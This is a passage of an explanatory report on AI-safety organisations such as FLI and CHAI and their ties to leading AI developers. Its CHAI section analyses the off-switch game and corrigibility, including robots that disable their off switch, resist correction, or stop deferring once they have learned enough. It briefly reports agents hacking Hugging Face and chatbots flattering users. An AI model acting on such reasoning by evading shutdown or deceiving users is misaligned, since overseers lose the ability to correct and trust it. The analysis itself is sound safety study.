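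The Asilomar AI Principles cover research, ethics and longer-term issues, and are more specific than the 2015 letter. For example, they call for teams to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and for strict control of any system that could improve itself. Hassabis, Sutskever and LeCun signed the principles, and California's legislature endorsed them in August 2018.

There is little sign that developers did anything because of the Asilomar principles. The principles had no deadlines, no reporting requirements and nobody to judge whether a signatory had broken one. Google published its own AI principles in 2018, but it did so during a staff revolt over Project Maven, which is a much better explanation than a conference 17 months earlier. Each Asilomar principle also needed the support of 90% of attendees, which made it unlikely that the list would include anything developers found burdensome.

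The promise to cooperate did not hold when it was first seriously tested. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried to launch its own chatbot, and in February 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, boasted that his company had made Google "dance". FHI's race model describes this situation quite well.

### The request for a pause

In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI tried to hold developers to the Asilomar principles they had signed. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* quoted the principle that people should plan for advanced AI with care and resources to match its importance, and said that nobody was doing so. The letter called on all developers to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a pause if developers refused. Developers would use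 the time to write shared safety rules that independent experts could audit.

More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Musk, Russell, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A few DeepMind researchers, including Krakovna, also signed, as did the head of Stability AI, which made an image generator. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign.

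No leading developer announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, and later claimed that the model beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks. Musk had registered an AI company, xAI, a few weeks before the letter came out.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that an early version had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, and that it wouldn't be "for some time". OpenAI may therefore have been doing roughly what FLI wanted for part of the six months. But Altman was describing a plan that OpenAI already had, so its training schedule doesn't by itself show that the letter succeeded.

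### Why the chief executives signed a different statement

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did sign a one-sentence statement on extinction from another body, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco. The center published the statement on 30 May 2023, calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Hinton and Bengio also signed it.

The two documents express similar beliefs, but only FLI's asked developers to give something up. The extinction statement contains no deadline, names no company and leaves open what anyone should do, so a chief executive could sign it and still approve a bigger training run. Doing both need not be hypocritical. A developer may think that AI could kill everyone, that its rivals will carry on regardless, and that it is more careful than they are. It would then expect pausing alone to hand the lead to someone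 more dangerous, but every developer can reason this way at once, including the careless ones.

FLI had anticipated this by asking everyone to stop together. A developer could have replied that it would pause if its main rivals did, and it would have lost little if they refused. None of the three chief executives made that offer in public at the time. That February, OpenAI had written that the leading projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power used for new models. FLI quoted the passage in its letter and wrote that the point had come.

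The wording was also open to fair objections. Nobody can be sure how powerful a model will be before training it, and OpenAI hadn't disclosed how much computing power it had used to train GPT-4, so outsiders had no clear limit to enforce. Musk's involvement can't have helped, as he had left OpenAI's board and become one of its loudest critics. But a developer that wanted a pause could have proposed a better threshold. The chief executives seem to have ignored one document and signed the other mainly because of what they would lose by stopping.

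### The charge of hype

Some of the angriest criticism of the pause letter came from researchers it cited. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, describes language models as stitching together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. FLI cited the paper to support the letter's claim that advanced AI poses profound risks to society. The four researchers published a reply within days.

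Bender and her colleagues accused FLI of "fearmongering and AI hype". They argued that its warning of "powerful digital minds" made companies' products sound far more capable than they were and drew attention to an imagined future instead of present harms. They said companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data, producing vast amounts of synthetic text and images, and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and label what their machines produce. They also objected to describing machines as if they had minds, because they held the people who build them responsible.

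Tegmark replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. He said that citing a paper meant claiming its support for one sentence, not for the whole letter. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long argued that language models were overrated, signed despite reservations about the text. He worried about unreliable systems in wide use, whether or not they were close to superintelligence. The letter also mentions propaganda and lost jobs, and Bender and her colleagues supported some of its requests, such as watermarks on synthetic content.

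The charge of advertising is weak against the pause letter, because few companies promote a product by demanding that everybody stop making it. It is more plausible for the extinction statement, since a chief executive gave nothing up by signing it and doing so suggested that his product was enormously powerful. But many of the other signatories had nothing to sell, and Hinton had left Google that month so that he could speak freely about the dangers. The claim that dangerous capabilities are mostly hype has also become harder to defend since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

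The charge of distraction can be partly tested. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about existential risks from AI became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. This is decent evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both, but the experiments don't show how legislators divide their limited time or how funders divide their limited budgets.

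### The call for a prohibition

FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". FLI has since counted 134,015 signatures. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, as did Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. In a poll commissioned by FLI and published three days before the statement, about three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development.

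The statement avoids the pause letter's awkward threshold by seeking to ban a result instead of a size of training run. But any developer can deny that the system it is training will turn out to be superintelligent, and it is unclear who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. FLI had, however, moved from mainly asking developers to restrain themselves to wanting governments to stop them, and it intended the range of signatories to show politicians that voters of all kinds would approve.

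No chief executive of a leading developer signed. About two weeks later Suleyman, who had helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference and now headed Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence", which he promised to keep under human control. Over ten years, developers' leaders had signed FLI documents calling for research or good intentions, but not those calling for restraint.

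### Brussels

FLI has had its most tangible success with legislators. In June 2020 it organised a letter urging the European Commission to take account of AI's future capabilities and resist industry lobbying, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Our history*. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, mostly regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Tegmark testified to the European Parliament about such models in March 2022. Lobbyregister's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, lists regulating them as FLI's aim for the Act. The final law regulates them and places extra duties on the makers of the most powerful ones. NEWS.am, relaying a report by Politico, described FLI as having influenced some of the Act's most controversial parts, with Google and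 Microsoft on the losing side. This is better evidence of influence than FLI has for any of its open letters, because its lobbying came before the change and outside observers noticed its role. However, the release of ChatGPT during the negotiations is a strong rival explanation, because it made general-purpose models impossible to ignore. FLI next turned to the code of practice that explains how developers can comply. It wanted the code to require testing by qualified, independent third parties, according to Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025). The version published in July 2025 asks for outside evaluation of the most powerful models, with exceptions, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it.

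### The campaigns of 2026

In 2026 FLI has campaigned on subjects closer to most people's lives, while also publicly grading developers on safety. In February, after an ultimatum from the US Department of War, Tegmark argued that people's safety and rights must not depend on "a company's internal policy" and that legislators should write the limits into law. In March, to address dangerous companion apps, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with FLI on a form for reporting harm from AI and a course for crisis counsellors. Later that month FLI published the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, in which a broad coalition opposes replacing people in ever more roles and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. Bender and her colleagues had raised some of the same concerns in 2023. FLI is also asking Germany to open negotiations on a treaty that would ban weapons operating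 outside meaningful human control, according to Lobbyregister's *Future of Life Institute* (2026). Its American lobbying filings total about $450,000 up to March 2026, compared with $5.8 million spent on marketing and communications in 2025 alone, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute*.

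## The Center for Human-Compatible AI and machines uncertain about human preferences

Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016. He was already one of the world's best-known computer scientists and had written the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. His reputation gave AI researchers who ignored warnings from philosophers more reason to listen to him.

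Open Philanthropy funded CHAI's launch with a grant of $5,555,550 over five years. It hoped that an academic centre would help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to enter. Carmichael reports in *How UC Berkeley's New Center Could Prevent a Military A.I. Apocalypse* that other funders also contributed. In June 2026 CHAI held its tenth annual workshop at Asilomar, where the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had agreed its principles nine years earlier. CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) describes a retreat for about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers. It was held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it, so the public is unlikely to learn whether the workshop changed the mind of anyone at an AI developer.

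Russell thinks AI researchers made a basic mistake when they set out to build machines that pursue whatever objective their designers write down. People are bad at writing down what they want. For example, a vacuum robot rewarded for each bit of dirt it cleans up will do best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes a machine whose only aim is to satisfy people's preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from what people do. He had already said at the centre's launch that having designers specify a robot's values "would probably be a disaster", in a statement quoted in Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots*.

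### A game with one shared reward

Russell had worked since the 1990s on inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward, while the inverse version observes someone's behaviour and infers the reward they seem to be pursuing. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two problems with using this method to teach a machine what people want. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could learn to seek coffee for itself. And somebody who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because the robot never learns where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot boils dry.

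Their alternative, which researchers now often call an assistance game, has two players, a human and a robot:

- The reward depends on the state of the world, on what both players do, and on a number θ that represents what the human wants.
- The human knows θ. The robot doesn't, but both players know how likely each value of θ was at the start.
- On every turn, both players see the state of the world, choose an action, and see what the other one did.
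- Both players receive the same reward, which is the human's.

The robot does well only if the human does, so the robot has a reason to learn the human's preferences and the human has a reason to teach them. Designers therefore don't have to program these aims separately.

In the paper's example, the human makes two items of office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48, she gets the most from her own two items by making two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot then learns that she prefers paperclips but not by how much, so it makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth only 1, but the robot concludes that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's because it has a better estimate of her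 preferences.

A robot that only watches can also reach a limit on what it can learn. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves this for a person with one of two possible goals. If every action that is sensible for the first goal is also sensible for the second, watching her act can't make the robot sure that she has the first, however rational it assumes she is.

Assistance games are hard to solve, although Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors proved that they are much easier than most games in which two players have different information, because the robot only has to track the current state and its beliefs about θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a faster method and tested it in a simulated kitchen, where a robot works out which recipe a person has in mind from the ingredients she picks up and the ones she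 leaves. The paper describes this as "still far" from dealing with human values in the real world.

### The off-switch game

CHAI's best-known result is an argument that a machine uncertain about human preferences would let people switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that could take some action but isn't sure whether the person it works for would want it to. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

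Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −12. She knows which is true.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −12 | 1.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting beats the next-best option by 4.8, the expected loss she prevents by switching the robot off when the action is bad (0.4 × 12). The general proof works the same way. If the person always judges correctly, the robot never loses by waiting, and it gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain which it is gains nothing by waiting.

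The agent in MIRI's shutdown problem was at best indifferent to its off switch. This robot has a reason to keep the switch working, because a press gives it information about its goal. If lightning triggered the switch half the time, regardless of whether the action was good, waiting would be worth only 0.6 and the robot would do better to act at once.

But people make mistakes. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever kind of action it is. She then lets a good action go ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

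0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 12 × e = 6 − 10.8e.

The value of waiting falls to 1.2, the value of acting at once, when e is 4.8 ÷ 10.8, or about 0.44. The robot therefore defers to anyone who is wrong less than about 44% of the time, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. This offers limited reassurance because the threshold depends on how unsure the robot is. If it becomes 95% confident that the action is good, acting at once is worth 8.9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.1e, so it does better not to ask a person who is wrong more than about 6% of the time.

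Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but they find the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the person's reliability. They don't think a machine should always defer to people. For example, they argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

A robot that is too uncertain keeps waiting when it could be useful, or chooses badly among its options, so designers can't solve this by making it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows with the number of options. The robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes a fine balance between a robot that is too certain to be safe and one that is too uncertain to be useful.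 In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot that works for a fallible person leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty alone isn't always enough.

The result also depends on the game having only one round. Suppose a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. It proposes the first, and the person tells it to switch off. The robot now knows that the first action is bad, but it can do better over the remaining 99 rounds by staying on and asking about the second. An easy fix for this case is to let the person say "wait" as well as "switch off", so that an order to switch off means there is nothing better to try. But a robot that asked permission for every small action, such as rinsing a plate, would be unbearable, so in practice it will sometimes have to act without asking.

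### If the model of the person is wrong

The off-switch argument assumes that the robot has a sound way to interpret what people do. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), which MIRI funded, shows what can happen when it doesn't. In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Since θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the risky option is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. But one robot in ten has a programming error, a plus sign where there should be a minus, so it calculates the value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

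This robot is properly uncertain about θ, but that makes no difference because its formula makes the risky option better than the safe one whatever θ is. If the person tells it to stop, it will carry on, so a shutdown button doesn't help when the robot decides for itself whether to obey. In 5% of cases the robot has the error and θ is 1, and these cases lower the average result by 2.5. Nobody can earn more than 2 in any case, so the game isn't worth playing however well the person gives her orders.

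If the designers hard-wire the robot to obey the button, the person can achieve an average of 0.9. But the loss returns if the robot can get around the button. Carey concludes that people need a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough to check thoroughly, works even if the rest of the program is wrong, and gives the robot no reason to damage it.

CHAI's researchers didn't really dispute this. The off-switch paper had already listed wrong models as a subject for future work. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda co-written by Andrew Critch of CHAI, accepts Carey's point that a machine may still resist correction if its designers specify its uncertainty badly.

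The Berkeley group also had a partial remedy for mistakes in the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposes that a robot should treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what she wants, not as a complete definition of it. For example, a designer in a warm city might reward a delivery robot for short routes and penalise it for driving over flower beds, without thinking about ice. If the robot later came to a frozen river and took its reward literally, it would treat the ice as harmless. A robot using inverse reward design would infer that she could have written the same reward whether or not she minded ice, because there was none where she tested the robot. Since it wouldn't know whether she minded, it would take the bridge instead.

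According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the place where they test the robot. The robot also needs a range of possible true rewards and a feasible way to estimate how likely each one is. The method would help with an oversight like the ice, but not with Carey's robot if the error were in the part of the program that does the estimating.

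### If the machine has finished learning

Yudkowsky's objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference, applies even if the program has no bugs. A machine defers because the person knows something it doesn't. If it can learn this by watching her, it can eventually stop deferring. And if it can foresee that, it has a reason to avoid being switched off in the meantime.

In the off-switch example, a robot has an expected payoff of 6 if it disables its switch, studies the person until it knows whether the action is good, and then decides. If it defers to her, its expected payoff is 6 − 10.8e, which is lower if she ever makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors anticipated this, writing in their conclusion that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

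This is harmless if the robot learns the right thing, because the person gets the full 6, but disastrous if it becomes confident of the wrong thing and she can no longer stop it. Russell and Yudkowsky argued about how likely that is in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an article on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*. The article describes a hypothetical machine that thinks people want the universe full of paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. The machine asks what their favourite colour is, learns that it's red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

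Russell replied that this could happen only if the designers had given every other human wish a probability of zero. A machine that starts with a broad range of possibilities never becomes completely certain, so it keeps asking and acts cautiously. He added that if the machine's final estimate of what people want were off by only 0.1%, they would probably still be far better off than if they had done everything themselves. He also considered a machine that refuses to be switched off so that it can keep watching people. Watching is itself an action, he pointed out, so if the machine isn't sure that people will accept it, for example because it is blocking a railway line, it has a reason to ask.

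Yudkowsky answered that a machine would stop asking, even if it was still uncertain, once it expected that more evidence wouldn't be worth the trouble of gathering. It would then act on its average estimate. He thinks that any learning rule people currently know how to write would leave that estimate so far from human values that acting on it would destroy everything people care about. If somebody found a perfect rule, the machine would be safe to leave in charge, but it still wouldn't let anyone correct it.

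Russell is right that the paperclip example assumes its conclusion, but a designer could get the same result through a much less silly mistake. Suppose a machine takes whatever people do as evidence of what they want. It will conclude that an addict wants the drug, and it will become more confident the longer it watches. Giving it a broader range of possible wishes doesn't help, because the mistake is in how it infers wishes from behaviour. It would also have to consider the many ways people can act against their own wishes. Nobody has a complete list of those ways, so a machine could well end up both confident and wrong. It is much less clear how badly that would go, and neither Russell nor Yudkowsky offered evidence about it. Yudkowsky's claim that everything of value would be lost is far stronger than the claim that some error would remain.

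The article also raises a more practical objection. Developers build their models by gradient descent, and nobody knows where in that process to insert an instruction to be uncertain about what people want. Russell replied that this is a problem for deep learning, not for AI in general, and that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, combines a neural network with old-fashioned search. His answer is fair, but the systems that developers sell are mostly neural networks, and language models have no explicit θ.

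Other researchers have started to rely less on uncertainty. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi claims the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. His agent has five separate goals in strict order of priority. Deferring to people and keeping the off switch available rank above the task, so no amount of success at the task can make up for disobedience. This design is closer to the separate safeguard Carey wanted than to CHAI's original idea. Designers would still have to get a real system to adopt those goals.

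### Where training from human preferences came from

CHAI's most plausible claim to have changed developer practice concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard part of training chatbots. The method clearly resembles the centre's work, since a machine learns what people want from the choices they make. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the crucial early paper, had six authors, three at OpenAI, three at DeepMind and none at CHAI.

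Researchers trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari games without giving them the score or the goal. A program tried different actions, and a person watched two clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A separate neural network, the reward predictor, learned to score clips in a way that matched these choices. The program then practised to increase its predicted score, which produced new clips for people to compare.

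The predictor turns a pair of scores into a probability:

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(score 1) ÷ [exp(score 1) + exp(score 2)]

If the clips score 3 and 2, for example, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is 73%. When people's choices differ from the predictions, training adjusts the scores. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the odds that one will beat the other. To allow for careless answers, the researchers assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time.

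The method needed little human effort. Contractors took three to five seconds over each comparison, and between half an hour and five hours of their time was enough for most of the standard tasks. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback. A backflip is easy for a person to recognise but hard to define in a formula. Developers later applied the same approach to language models, with people comparing written answers instead of clips.

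Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as papers by Akrour and co-authors from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of collecting comparisons closely follows a 2012 paper by Wilson and co-authors. They describe their main contribution as making the approach work with modern deep learning. They cite an article by Russell, alongside Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as a source of the worry that machines might pursue the wrong objectives. They also cite Russell's early work on inverse reinforcement learning, but say the method doesn't suit their problem because people can't easily demonstrate how to move a robot with many joints. They mention CHAI's game once, in the section on related work, where they say their method could also be seen as an instance of it.

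CHAI therefore passes the easier parts of the test for influence. The paper on assistance games came out a year earlier, and the developers' researchers had read and acknowledged it. There was also personal contact through Pieter Abbeel, who co-authored both the assistance-game and off-switch papers and listed OpenAI among his affiliations on the latter. But earlier work is a much stronger explanation for the method, because the comparisons and the learned reward came from work published four years before CHAI existed, and the remaining technical problem was scale. Developers would very probably have had the method by about the same time without the centre.

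Christiano and his co-authors also left out the part of CHAI's idea that was supposed to make a machine safe. In an assistance game, the robot stays uncertain about human preferences while it works, which gives it an incentive to seek and follow human guidance. Christiano's team did train several reward predictors at once and used their disagreements to choose which clips to show people, though on some tasks this made the results worse. But the program was trained to maximise the predictors' average score, so it had no incentive to stop and ask. People could only judge clips and had no way to teach the program by other means or switch it off.

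Russell himself is unhappy with how learning from people has turned out. In *TI pioneer*, a November 2026 interview in Estonian with ERR Novaator, he complains that reinforcement learning has trained chatbots to please their users, so they tell people what they hope to hear even when it is false. He would prefer machines that are never quite certain of their objective and that consider the interests of all humanity, not just those of one user.

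### People who went from Berkeley to developers

CHAI probably has a stronger claim to influence through staff. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the papers on assistance games and the off switch, later went to Google DeepMind to lead its work on AI safety and alignment. Rohin Shah wrote his doctoral thesis at CHAI, then joined DeepMind's safety team and became one of its senior researchers. Both have therefore had a say in how a leading developer handles safety.

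The centre mattered more to Shah's career than to Dragan's. Dragan was already a successful specialist in how robots and people work together, and a developer might have hired her anyway. Shah started his doctorate on getting computers to write programs, then switched to AI safety. Without a centre at Berkeley, he would have found it harder to switch and still finish his degree. Open Philanthropy had made its grant partly to support moves like his.

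Their careers don't show that DeepMind adopted the centre's core idea. No leading developer has said that it trains its main models as players in an assistance game, or that it relies on a model's uncertainty about human preferences to keep the model from resisting shutdown. Hadfield-Menell, lead author on both papers, became a professor at MIT.

### Russell as a public figure

Russell is now better known for his warnings about AI than for his theorems. He signed FLI's 2015 letter and its 2023 request for a pause. He also founded the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which gives him a platform outside Berkeley and held its first conference in Paris in February 2025.

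In 2026 he was calling for a moratorium on AI development until it was safe. He told Sinha, in *AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct*, that the moratorium could be very short, because anyone who built safe AGI tomorrow would be free to go ahead. But he also asked what chance of failure people should accept when failure could mean extinction, and suggested one in a million or one in a trillion. Nobody can currently show that an AI system is anywhere near that safe, so the moratorium might last a long time. He would start with a few obviously unacceptable behaviours, such as systems copying themselves uncontrollably, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons.

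When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September for a slower pace, Russell compared merely slowing down to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* reports that he wants fixed conditions a system must meet before release, as aircraft and medicines must. He thought Amodei was really asking for the same thing. When OpenAI scrapped a planned model over its test results, Russell said "I think it's about time", according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

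Russell also has access to the developers' chief executives. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, he told Gilman that one of them, whom he wouldn't name, expected governments to act only after a Chernobyl-scale disaster and considered this the best case. He also said that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both declared in 2026 that they would stop if everyone else did, an offer neither had made in public in 2023. Russell had argued for a pause throughout, but so had many others, and he didn't claim credit for the change. There is no public record of a chief executive changing a decision after talking to him.

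His advice on off switches has also become less theoretical. In the Estonian interview, he says that AI agents need a universal kill switch based on a cryptographic code that a dangerous model can't crack, disable or delete when it copies itself. The off-switch paper looked for a machine with an incentive to leave its switch alone, while the new proposal is for the machines developers actually build, which may lack that incentive.

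## The organisations' part in founding and governing DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chief executives all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, have old ties to the organisations. DeepMind's founders met their first large investor through the Singularity Summit, a conference that MIRI ran under its former name. Two of OpenAI's founders had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round. If these ties mattered to the companies' founding, people who feared advanced AI helped create the companies now closest to building it.

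### DeepMind and the 2010 Singularity Summit

The earliest link is also the weakest. According to the Wikipedia article *Shane Legg*, the Singularity Institute gave Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, a $10,000 prize for the doctorate he finished in 2008. An older version of the article credits the prize to a Canadian Singularity Institute and cites only the introduction to an interview on a self-published blog. If this account is right, the institute had noticed Legg two years before he helped to start DeepMind, but the prize was for work he had already done and was too small to fund an AI company.

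The Summit mattered more. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that Demis Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, who funded the conference. In August 2010 Hassabis gave a talk there on how brain research could guide the building of AGI, and his opening slide showed DeepMind's name in public for the first time. DeepMind later raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel.

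The talk is on the public record and came before the funding. The account of Hassabis's motives is less certain because he refused to speak to Hodson, whose sources were mostly anonymous. But it fits what Hassabis did next and suggests that the institute gave DeepMind a useful introduction.

This doesn't suggest that the institute's warnings had much to do with DeepMind's founding. Thiel had told the 2009 Summit that his biggest fear was that the Singularity, when machines rapidly outgrow human intelligence, would take too long to arrive. He was less afraid of a robot uprising. Hassabis had been preparing to work on AI for years. In 1997 he told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player, and he later took a doctorate in neuroscience to learn what AI could borrow from the brain. He would almost certainly have tried to start the company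 without the Summit. He might have needed longer to raise the money, because few investors took AGI seriously in 2010 and one man supplied 70% of what he raised.

By his own account, Tallinn took no part in DeepMind's first funding round, but his fund invested in the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. A stake that small might give an investor a chance to be heard, but not control of the company. By then, other people were also willing to invest.

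Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. One of Hodson's sources said that in the year before the sale, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which put any future AGI under the control of an Ethics Board. The organisations would have liked this arrangement, but Hassabis had an obvious reason of his own to want it, since he was selling his company and didn't want to lose control of its research.

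Outside oversight soon failed, as Sebastian Mallaby recounts in his 2026 book on Hassabis and DeepMind. A board that included outsiders met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and never met again. Five years after the sale, one of Hodson's sources still believed that the agreement gave DeepMind strong legal protection, and another said that all three founders sat on the Ethics Board. The board's membership was secret, and outsiders could not see it use any power it had.

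### What OpenAI's founders wrote at the time

The organisations' influence on Sam Altman is much better documented. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post from early 2015, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He described Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the topic. His argument that a machine could wipe people out just by taking their resources for its own goals closely follows Bostrom's.

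*Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* also reproduces the sequel, in which Altman asked governments to regulate the technology by monitoring the leading projects, requiring safeguards, and funding groups that complied. He thanked Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI, for reading drafts. He also mentioned the "AI-in-a-box thought experiments", in which an AI tries to talk its way out of confinement, an idea Yudkowsky had made popular.

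Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, adding that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A commenter on *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* says both men met Bostrom at least once in 2015. But Musk's interest in the subject is older than the book. He invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, and said he did so to keep an eye on the technology.

The founders' private emails, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, show how worry about AI led to a plan for a research group. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he had considered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and concluded "almost definitely not". If so, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed a small group with safety as a "first-class requirement". Its five governors would be Musk,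 Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. Altman also suggested holding back a public letter about regulation until the project was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

Musk had agreed to the outline for OpenAI in June, before the failed meeting at SpaceX in August. The meeting therefore can't have led him to start OpenAI, as one popular account claims, and can only have strengthened his resolve.

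The emails also show that Musk was afraid of Google, a motive that didn't come from the organisations. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and two months later that he and the others had created OpenAI so that no one company or person would control AI. Elektor Magazine's *OpenAI* quotes Altman saying much the same in public, that AI should be "freely available to everyone".

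That plan worried people who agreed with Bostrom. In January 2016 Musk forwarded his colleagues an email that called openness dangerous and cited "Should AI Be Open?", an essay on *Slate Star Codex*, a blog popular with rationalists. The essay warned that if unsafe AI is easier to build than safe AI, publishing everything helps the least scrupulous builder. Ilya Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit, and that sharing the science was the right strategy for now, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered, "Yup". The criticism reached the founders within weeks of the launch, but there is no sign that it changed their plans.

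There is good evidence that the organisations influenced OpenAI's founding. Their work came first, and Altman acknowledged Bostrom before the company existed. It is much less clear what would have happened without them. Musk would still have feared Google, and Altman, who had studied AI at Stanford, might well have wanted to build AI. But they would have been less likely to set up a nonprofit whose board had to consent before it released anything that might endanger humanity, a rule Altman proposed for the bylaws that November.

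The courts are unlikely to settle the question. Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and later accused Altman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he asked for $150 billion in damages, payable to a charitable trust. In May 2026 an advisory jury took two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* points out that the jurors never weighed the merits. OpenAI maintains that Musk left because he couldn't get majority equity and full control. The emails are genuine evidence from the time, but they became public during a dispute in which each side had reason to choose the ones that helped it.

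### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

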